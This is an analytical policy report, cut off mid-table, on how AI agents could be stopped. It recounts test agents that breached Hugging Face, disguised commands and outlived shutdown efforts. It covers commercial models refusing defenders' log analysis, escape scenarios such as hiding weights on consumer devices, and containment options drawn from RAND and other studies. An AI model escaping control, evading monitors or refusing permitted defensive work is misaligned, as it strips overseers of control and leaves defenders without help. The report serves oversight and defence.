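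The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes. On 27 June the alert worked and staff looked into it, but they did not think they had the reason they needed to stop the run. The new rule would instead require them to justify letting it continue. The rule is easy to follow while alerts are rare, but several false alarms a day would put staff under pressure to clear them quickly, and it might gradually lose its effect.

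OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next group of agents, whose actions may look different, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident.

A simpler measure is to limit how long agents can work. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message board. Many were also attempting tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. A time limit doesn't require detecting or judging what an agent is doing. However, the test was run to measure what a persistent model can do, and a time limit would make it a worse measure of that.

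Investigators also need reliable records to confirm that agents have stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its monitors read. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that the agents cannot reach. A separate record matters because agents that could edit every log could make a continuing attack look finished.

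### Hosted models that would not help the investigators

The records contained more than 17,000 actions, so Hugging Face needed AI to work out what the agents had done. Its staff first sent the material to commercial models that run on their developers' computers. The models' safety systems blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

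The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Forlini describes the refusals as a problem in fighting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions them only in connection with analysing the logs. It is therefore unclear whether the refusals delayed removing the agents.

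Defenders can therefore also depend on a service whose owner can refuse their requests, as Hugging Face learned during an emergency. It made sense for the safety systems to block its requests, because an attacker could send the same commands and claim to be investigating them. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards, but it advised other defenders to test a model on their own computers before they need one.

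OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Like Ukraine's list of Starlink terminals, the programme works best for those who register before an emergency. Small companies are the least likely to have registered and the least able to run a large model themselves.

### Agents that outsiders may not notice

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported.

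Hugging Face at least knew that somebody was attacking it. If an agent under test instead sent false information through a form on a public website, the people who run the site might delete the message as spam. They would have no reason to think an AI agent sent it, so they would not look for an operator who could stop the agent. When an agent does something this small and ordinary, the people affected may depend entirely on the operator to notice.

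### Why two lost data centres matter more than one

All these agents ran on computers whose owners could switch them off. In March 2026, during the Iran war, strikes on Amazon's data centres disabled the computers themselves. Amazon said at the time that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The buildings lost power, and water from fire-fighting added to the damage.

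Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one of them, but close enough to copy data between them almost instantly. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates region.

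The design works well against accidents. Suppose each zone is out of action on one day in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least two of the three fail on the same day is:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about once in 900 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the design relies on data centres failing independently. In an attack they don't, because somebody who can hit one data centre can probably hit another on the same night.

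Losing two zones is also much worse than losing one. Many databases keep a copy of their data in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies have recorded it, which prevents the copies from drifting apart if they lose contact. Such a database can still accept changes after losing one zone. If it loses two, it has to stop accepting them, even if the last copy is intact. A bank's customers might then be able to see their balances but not make a payment.

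The last zone may not have enough computers either. If the three had shared the work equally, losing one would increase the load on each of the others by 50%, and losing two would triple the load on the third. Customers whose software could move between zones would all try to move it to the remaining zone at once.

Banking, payment, ride-hailing and delivery apps in the Emirates failed or became unreliable. Their users' only connection with the war was that they lived near it. A service that did not run in a damaged building could still fail if it relied on another company that did.

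### Moving the work elsewhere

Amazon warned early that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to regions in other countries. Moving was quicker than waiting for repairs because a customer can rent computers elsewhere within minutes, though how soon its service returns depends on preparation.

A customer who already has a recent copy of the data in another region can start the software there and redirect users to it. A customer whose copies are all in the affected region must first get the data out, possibly from a damaged zone and while other customers are doing the same. Banks and public bodies can also face legal limits on storing data abroad, so the services people need most may be the hardest to move.

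An AI model would be fairly easy to move by comparison. If its weights fill 500 gigabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 500 × 8 ÷ 10 = 400 seconds, or less than seven minutes. If the operator already keeps a copy abroad, there is nothing to transfer. Bombing a data centre would therefore be a poor way to remove the model, although it would stop the copies running inside.

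The operator would still need somewhere to run the agent. Amazon's customers were able to move, but that does not show that an unwanted agent could. The customers had accounts in good standing and a supplier that wanted to help them. An unwanted agent might have neither, and cloud companies that knew about it would try to keep it out.

### Force against distributed compute

The strikes show that a few drones can disable a large amount of computing power for a long time, whatever software it is running and whether or not the owner agrees. Taking down a botnet or an account is never as certain to work. A data centre cannot move out of the way, and its defences have to stop every drone.

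They also show that destroying a data centre is indiscriminate. Suppose an agent used 800 of a data centre's 40,000 chips. Destroying the building would stop the agent, but 98% of the lost computing power would have been doing other work. Amazon could have switched off one customer's machines in the same building without harming the rest. Force would make sense only if the owner refused to act or had lost control of the building, and neither was true in March.

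The attackers were not trying to eliminate a particular program, so they did not have to find every copy of one, which is the hardest part of the problem. Nor did anyone have to check afterwards whether it was still running somewhere else. To stop an agent spread over ten data centres in six countries, an attacker would have to find all ten and reach them before anyone copied the weights to an eleventh. The attacker would also have to attack several states, some of which might have been willing to switch the machines off if asked.

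OpenAI's agents were much easier to stop than that. One company controlled the computers they ran on, and its staff wanted to stop the agents once they understood what was happening. It still took OpenAI ten days to find and shut down the last saved version.

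## Policy studies of stopping AI agents across many computers

Policy researchers have begun to study what governments could do about an AI system that, unlike OpenAI's agents, runs on computers in many countries and has no operator willing or able to stop it. Nobody has tried their larger proposals. The studies can describe the conditions a measure would need to work, but they can't provide evidence that it does.

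### Three options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three options: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because they could have worldwide effects and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. The paper covers only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

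Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, but notes that these would probably be critical to an overall strategy. The paper therefore covers the options that might remain if these more ordinary measures failed.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt or destroy electronics on the ground. How much damage this would do is highly uncertain, and there is no practical way to find out without setting one off. Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centers may weaken it more than most. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers.

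The United States would also need enough weapons. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would have a strong enough effect over about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations. Targeting a known set of data centres would take far fewer, but then there would be less harmful ways to stop the AI.

Even a successful attack would have to do more damage to the AI than to the people fighting it, who would lose much of their own power, communications and computing. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that the explosions were not an attack on them. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

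The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disrupting the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major junctions and undersea cables.

Disrupting the traffic system would require control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. The address system seems an easier target, since the organisations that run its core are in the United States or allied countries. But both approaches assume that the AI needs these systems as human users do, and a capable AI might manage without them. Physical disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites and would probably only slow the traffic. Vermeer thinks disrupting either system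 may be feasible for a time, but considers physical disconnection infeasible with today's internet.

Shutting down the internet globally would cause enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces all use it. Even Russia's far more limited shutdowns cut people off from warnings of drone attacks. A global shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, without using the internet.

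The third option is to release other AI systems. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both the vermin and the hunter/killer AI would have to be able to break into computers. The vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Vermeer considers an off-switch for them desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover it and use it. The hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to win while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that nobody could achieve both. It might have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal what it used.

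Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. They would do less damage to infrastructure if they behaved as intended. But vermin that take computing power from a rogue AI would also take it from everything else on the same machines, and a hunter that escaped control would be a second rogue AI. Even Welchia, a far simpler program, overloaded networks in 2003 while removing another worm.

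Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, first using AI tools to hunt the rogue AI, then restricting the internet, and keeping a nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. This order makes sense because the AI tools would need the internet to reach the rogue AI's copies, but leaving it on would also let the rogue AI keep using it.

These results are discouraging, but they concern a scenario close to the worst imaginable. They provide little evidence about whether an AI could be stopped if it had reached three cloud providers and been noticed on the second day.

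### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers a wider range of incidents. Its framework first separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan can help only in the costly cases, so people can only try to make the impossible ones less likely beforehand, for example by making sure that power stations can always be shut down by hand.

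Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no AI is trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a market of money before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately undermines human control and adapts as people respond.

Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which are automatic, arranged in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after prices fall steeply. In adversarial cases, officials need to escalate, authorising increasingly severe measures and keeping each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The table summarises the measures at three levels of severity.

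| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data centre | Automatic off-switches, pauses for human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with help from other countries |
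| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across many countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political opposition, since markets, reactors and power grids already have them. Circuit breakers are mostly unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if somebody tampers with it. This makes sense for one company's agents, but on a national network it would give attackers an easy way to cause an outage.

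The biggest practical difficulty is deciding which kind of incident is happening. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges this as a serious limitation. Real cases may not fit either type. OpenAI's agents, for example, were only trying to pass a test, yet they soon got round a fix, so a circuit breaker with a quick reset would have been the wrong response.

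It is also unclear when to move up a class. Gruetzemacher suggests doing so when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the stronger measures would cause. This rule would discourage overreaction, but it could delay action too long, because a shutdown can only prevent future damage. Suppose an incident has cost $1 billion so far and will cost another $100 billion if nobody stops it. A shutdown that costs $20 billion and has a 50% chance of working would prevent $50 billion in damage on average. The shutdown is worth ordering immediately, even though the damage so far is only a twentieth of its cost.

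Preparation can reduce the harm a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher recommends reserves of food, medicine and backup power, so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. The framework also includes the idea that such preparations would deter an AI from trying to take control. This seems to be the weakest part of the argument, since nobody knows whether an AI would weigh a threat as a government does. The preparations would be useful in other disasters anyway.

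### Why containment has to last

If authorities cut off the networks or power that a rogue AI uses, then restore them without removing the AI, the danger returns. Gruetzemacher compares this to resetting the clock. The danger could be greater the second time, because the AI may have learned from its failed attempt.

In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI that expects a shutdown hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and restarts when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a large model across such devices might take too much computation and be extremely slow. But the hidden weights would be usable if somebody later moved them to suitable computers.

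Authorities could avoid the problem by leaving the restrictions in place permanently or by replacing the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do either unless the AI had already caused almost existential damage. In practice, authorities would have to decide when the remaining risk was low enough to lift the restrictions.

A simple model shows how long that could take. Suppose that a day of containment costs 1 unit and that the AI's return would cost 1,000. When containment begins, there is a 50% chance that a search would miss a working copy, and this chance halves with every 10 days of searching. Each extra day then removes about 6.7% of the remaining risk. If *s* is the chance that a copy still survives, another day is worthwhile as long as:

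0.067 × *s* × 1,000 > 1

This holds until *s* falls to about 1.5%, which takes 51 days. These numbers are invented, but even fairly successful searching would require nearly two months of containment, and there would still be a small chance of failure. If the search made no progress, extra days of containment would postpone the risk without reducing it. That might still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to make computers harder to break into.

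The daily harm and expense of a measure therefore matter a great deal. A cloud provider can keep one customer's account closed for years at almost no cost. No country could leave the internet off for 51 days without terrible consequences, so governments would have to lift the broadest measures first.

### Planning before an incident

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), reports that companies and governments have not agreed on what should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write clear rules for raising the alarm and practise using them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents. It also warns that ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before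 anyone notices.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, at which controls have failed and corrective measures do not work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of them. The scale could give officials in different organisations a common way to describe how bad things are. But a government would need to attach actions to the lower levels, because level 5 would be too late to start planning a shutdown.

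*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the broadest statement of what researchers think is missing, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The previous year's version covered risk assessment, safe development and control. The new one adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

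Its recommendations on incident response include sharing incident reports, as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data, and improving how institutions recover from disruption. It is a research agenda rather than an emergency plan, so it does not settle who should act first. A companion report on AI agents suggests a need for responses between letting an agent continue and shutting it down, such as slowing it down or blocking its access to sensitive systems. It also recommends ways to undo an agent's actions, which would be very useful for restoring a deleted database but could not reverse the leak of a password or the copying of model weights.

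The companion report's controls are for agents that malfunction or that somebody has compromised or misused. The report does not deal with an agent that works as its developer built it and pursues the wrong goal effectively.

A Chinese national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and the Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. For incidents that cross borders, the British think tank Chatham House proposes ready-made procedures that international organisations could use without waiting for governments to negotiate. However, these organisations could not switch off anybody's computers themselves.

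### Closing accounts, cutting power and disabling chips

Most incidents would require much narrower measures than a global shutdown. A cloud provider can close the account that an agent runs on, and the developer of a hosted model can refuse the agent's requests. These measures are the quickest to impose, the easiest to reverse and the least likely to harm other customers. Casper and Mindermann note that in September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to use its Claude models to automate cyberattacks.

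The provider first has to know which account to close. An agent or its operator can spread the work over several accounts, hide what it is for, or use a stolen login. Checking customers' identities would help, but the operator could use front men, as Russian units did to get Starlink terminals. Closing too many accounts on weak evidence would also be harmful, since a hospital's booking system may look much like any other program.

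Confidential computing prevents a cloud provider from seeing what its customers run. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this privacy, but it would also hide an unwanted agent. The Singapore Consensus describes a partial solution, in which trusted hardware produces reliable statements about who is running what, where and at what scale, without revealing the rest. Engineers still have to make such systems efficient and build them into data centres.

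Cutting power to one site doesn't require anyone to identify the right account. Vermeer mentions it as a better choice than a nuclear pulse when the authorities know where the AI is running. But it harms the site's other customers, and it may achieve little unless the owner cooperates or the police go in, because data centres have backup batteries and generators.

A remote system for switching off power would itself be dangerous, since attackers could use it to cause blackouts. Gruetzemacher therefore wants large power systems to have a rapid shutdown that people operate physically and that nobody can bypass through a computer network. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. This protects the switch from remote attackers, but someone has to be on site to use it.

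An off-switch could also be built into the chip, either as a command that disables it or as a permission that expires unless an authority renews it. With expiring permissions, nobody has to find the agent, because every chip stops unless its permission is renewed. Gruetzemacher proposes something similar for robots, which would stop working without regular authorisation from a system under human control.

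Choosing how long the permission should last is difficult. If it lasts 30 days, an agent could keep running for up to 30 days after officials decide to stop it, or 15 on average. If it lasts one day, the agent stops within a day, but a renewal service outage longer than a day would stop everyone's chips.

The security objections to chip off-switches are serious:

- Anyone who stole the keys to the system could disable a large share of the world's AI computing, or demand a ransom for leaving it on. A rogue AI would have an obvious reason to try.
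- A flaw in hardware may be impossible to repair without replacing the chip.
- Owners have their chips in their possession and can try to remove or bypass the switch. The owners most likely to do so are the ones that the switch is meant to stop.
- Foreign customers may refuse to buy chips that another government can turn off.

The last objection has already come up in practice. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged hidden access in chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the following month its security chief argued publicly that built-in off-switches would create a single point of failure. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but Ukraine's loss of Starshield service in October 2026 suggests that customers are right to worry about who controls the switch.

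Chip off-switches would also take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use lack them and would keep working. Reliable reporting of what a chip is doing seems a better place to start, because it carries less risk than a switch that disables the chip and would make it easier for providers to close the right accounts.

### Who can order a shutdown

Most existing laws were written for other emergencies or apply to companies that are able to comply. Courts can authorise police to seize servers and remove software, as they do with botnets. In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president take over or close some communications facilities in wartime or certain emergencies, but lawyers disagree about how far this applies to the internet. British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which could cover a serious AI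 incident even though it does not mention AI.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose AI model or withdraw it from the market. The Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

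China's national AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems. Singapore's guidance on agents recommends that an off-switch run separately from the agent, where the agent cannot tamper with it. These measures require or encourage operators to have an off-switch, but they are less useful if the operator refuses to use it.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down all the copies they controlled. A bipartisan federal bill from September 2025 defined loss of control to include an AI that subverts shutdown mechanisms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the bill as giving the Department of Energy a possible role in evaluating such incidents.

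Anthropic circulated a disputed draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. It would let the government block the release or use of a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

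The court would decide every question without giving special weight to the views of the department or of outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This omission is strange because a sensible decision has to compare the two harms.

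Hashim argues that a dangerous model would be much harder to block under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill two House members introduced in July. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does credit the draft with good rules on company security and on handling containment failures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft put earlier ideas into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted in law. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said that Anthropic would revise it.

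There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a power to switch off a company's main product could be used to punish the company. The conflicting accounts of who ordered the Starshield restrictions show how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Judges can act quickly, as they did against TrickBot, though the No-IP case shows the risk of ruling before hearing the other side.

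Delay would be a problem under the Anthropic draft. Outside evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to prepare a detailed case. OpenAI's agents took over much of Hugging Face's system in a fraction of that time. To be both fast and fair, a law could let officials order a short suspension immediately and require them to justify it in court within a few days.

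A legal order also works only if the recipient can carry it out. If a model has escaped its developer's control, ordering the developer to withdraw it will not stop copies running elsewhere. Officials would need to reach the cloud providers and data-centre owners that host those copies, many of which might be in other countries.

### Drone methods and their nearest counterparts

Neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher compares AI measures with counter-drone methods, so all the pairings in this table are this report's own inferences, based on what the methods act on.

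| Drone method | Nearest published AI counterpart | What they have in common | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | Closing an account or cutting a network | Both remove a connection | Other copies may use other accounts or networks, and many people may share the network |
| Jamming satellite navigation | Disrupting the internet's address system | Both remove an aid to finding the way | The AI may have stored the addresses, while ordinary users have not |
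| Spoofing | None in these studies | – | – |
| Cyber takeover | Off-switches in chips | Both use the machine's own controls | The switch would have to work on chips with many owners |
| Projectiles, nets and lasers | Cutting power to a data centre or destroying it | Both disable the hardware | Stored weights survive elsewhere, and other customers lose their service |
| Interceptor drones | Hunter/killer AI | One machine pursues another | The hunter has to find every copy and may itself be hard to stop |
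| Microwaves | Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Both damage electronics over an area | The computers are indoors on several continents, and everyone nearby uses the same power grid |
| Failsafe | Circuit breaker | Both start automatically | Every owner would have to install one |

Digital vermin also resemble jamming, because they fill up something the machine needs. Unlike a jammer, which stops when somebody switches it off, they would keep spreading.

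The comparison between a microwave weapon and a nuclear pulse is physically the closest but probably the most misleading. A microwave weapon may be able to pick out one drone, but a nuclear pulse could not spare a hospital next to a data centre. Closing an account is more selective than any jammer because it affects only one customer. Unlike a drone's wreckage, however, a closed account provides no information about copies of the agent that never used it.

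### Does scarce hardware make AI easier to stop?

The optimistic case is that the most capable models need large numbers of chips, which are scarce and hard to hide, and that a rogue AI could not grow without using more of them. Governments and cloud providers could watch for unexpected chip use and close accounts without understanding the AI's plans. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that defenders don't need to outwit a superintelligent AI if their security depends on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around.

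The pessimistic case is that hardware can be visible without anyone knowing what it is running. An agent may use chips that belong to a legitimate customer, or persuade someone to host it. Agents also need less hardware as smaller models improve. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that models with publicly available weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model has a dangerous ability, anyone may therefore be able to download a different model with the same ability within about a year, and shutting down the closed model would not affect the downloaded copies.

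Cooperation by most owners might not be enough to eradicate a rogue AI. Suppose that the world has 10 million suitable chips and the owners of 95% of them would remove the AI within a day. The remaining 5% is 500,000 chips, enough to run 62,500 copies of the model if each copy needs eight. The AI would probably never get all of those chips, but a single copy running on eight of them would be enough for it to survive.

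The same numbers look much better for containment, because the maximum computing power available to the AI has fallen by a factor of 20. An AI that needed a million chips to do serious harm could no longer do it, but the reduction would be of little use if a few copies were enough, for example to help someone make a biological weapon.

The chance of stopping an AI agent also depends on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up spare copies or its own sources of computing power. Optimism is most justified then, because closing a few accounts might be enough to stop it. Vermeer's paper starts later, when the AI has already spread or is about to, so the options look much worse.

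The optimistic case therefore seems right about keeping a large AI system from growing, provided somebody notices it early and the hosts cooperate, but the pessimistic case is right about removing every copy. Which matters more depends on how much harm a few copies could do, and that changes with each new generation of models.

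## Wargames and crises: when stopping a machine escalates

When one government stops another's machine, the owner may retaliate, which can do more harm than the machine would have. Governments have very little experience of this with AI, so the evidence comes mainly from drones. Some of it is from wargames, in which people play officials responding to an invented crisis.

### Two versions of the same crisis

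Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a US military planning staff and had 30 minutes to draw up a response. The games took place at MIT and Harvard in autumn 2017 (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The scenario was the same for all seven teams, except that four learned the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

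None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. One of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Of the other three teams, two planned to strike Katunian military sites and one planned to attack any forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies.

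The drone teams still took the loss seriously. They worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would look weak and invite further attacks. One team threatened to use force if there was another attack.

The difference is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be the three with dead crews is 1 in 35. But seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. Even if teams that had lost a drone chose strikes half the time, all four would hold back in 1 of 16 experiments on average.

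The games also can't separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew dying. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident and varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers favoured stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

All the players were planning for the US military, and elected leaders might respond differently because they also have to think about voters. The drone was an old model that one player called "a mostly disposable asset", so the result may not apply to an expensive one or to repeated losses. Katunia followed a script and could not respond, so the games measured only the first step of a possible escalation.

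Lin-Greenberg also describes a pair of real incidents that looks much like the experiment. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran told the United Nations that the drone had entered its airspace despite repeated radio warnings, according to a collection of Iranian statements published by the United States Institute of Peace. The US military said the drone was over international waters, so the two governments disagreed about whether Iran had defended itself or attacked.

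President Donald Trump's military advisers proposed strikes on three sites in Iran. *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, 2019) reports that Trump asked how many people would die, was told 150, and called the strikes off. He wrote that they were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", as quoted in DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. In leaked documents, the British ambassador doubted Trump's explanation for calling off the strikes and thought it more likely that Trump had never fully supported them.

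If Trump's account is right, the absence of a pilot helped prevent an attack on Iran, but the US came close to attacking and the military had aircraft ready. No drone team in Lin-Greenberg's games proposed strikes. The games probably understate the pressure to retaliate in a crisis like this one, because the Global Hawk cost far more than a Predator and tensions were already high after US officials blamed Iran for damaging two tankers a week earlier.

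An Iranian commander said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. The US Navy gives the usual crew of a P-8 as nine. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane with people* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that a US official confirmed a P-8 was in the area but said it had stayed in international airspace. Iran had an obvious interest in appearing restrained, so its account calls for some caution. But if Iran did choose between the two aircraft, shooting down the drone let it use force without killing anyone. That made the shooting less dangerous and may also have made it more likely.

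### Poland, September 2025

The main provocation in Poland was the arrival of Russian drones, and shooting at them was the response. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War, but he saw no reason to think war was imminent.

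NATO held consultations and announced a new air-defence mission, Eastern Sentry, but did not retaliate against Russia with force. The UN Security Council met at Poland's request. Russia denied targeting Poland, while the head of Belarus's general staff said jamming by Russia and Ukraine had sent the drones off course.

The denial made it easier for Russia to accept the loss of the drones, since it could hardly demand compensation for machines it said it had not sent there. But the denial also meant that Russia faced few consequences for the incursion. *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) warned that a weak response would embolden Russia. It recommended tighter sanctions and more military support for Ukraine, which would impose greater consequences on Russia without NATO attacking it.

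That same month, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), an article about Lin-Greenberg's later book. The difference suggests that NATO is more willing to fire on aircraft without pilots, though the jets were also in Estonia only briefly, while the drones had flown deep into Poland. By 2026, NATO jets had fired at drones over all three Baltic states.

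### Fewer reprisals but more incidents

Lin-Greenberg thinks drones have two opposite effects: losing one creates less pressure to retaliate, but leaders take more risks because no pilot is in danger (talk in Boston, reported in Vercesi 2026, *The Remote Revolution*). In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force.

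Which effect matters more depends on the numbers. Suppose that two countries have two incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of starting a war. The chance of war that year is:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

If they use drones instead, each incident might have only a 1% chance of starting a war, but there might be 20 of them:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

With these invented figures, drones reduce the overall danger only if there are no more than about ten incidents a year. There is fairly good evidence that a single drone incident is less likely to escalate. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many extra incidents drones cause, so it is unclear whether they make war less likely overall.

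A government may not know who owns an AI agent or whether anybody is directing it. It may therefore be unable to judge whether shutting the agent down would provoke the owner, even though the agent, like a drone, has no pilot.

### An attack with no known author

RAND, which published Vermeer's paper on last-resort options, built an exercise around that problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

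In the first half, a huge cyberattack disrupts vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

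The players wanted very different responses depending on who was to blame, and China's role changed completely:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
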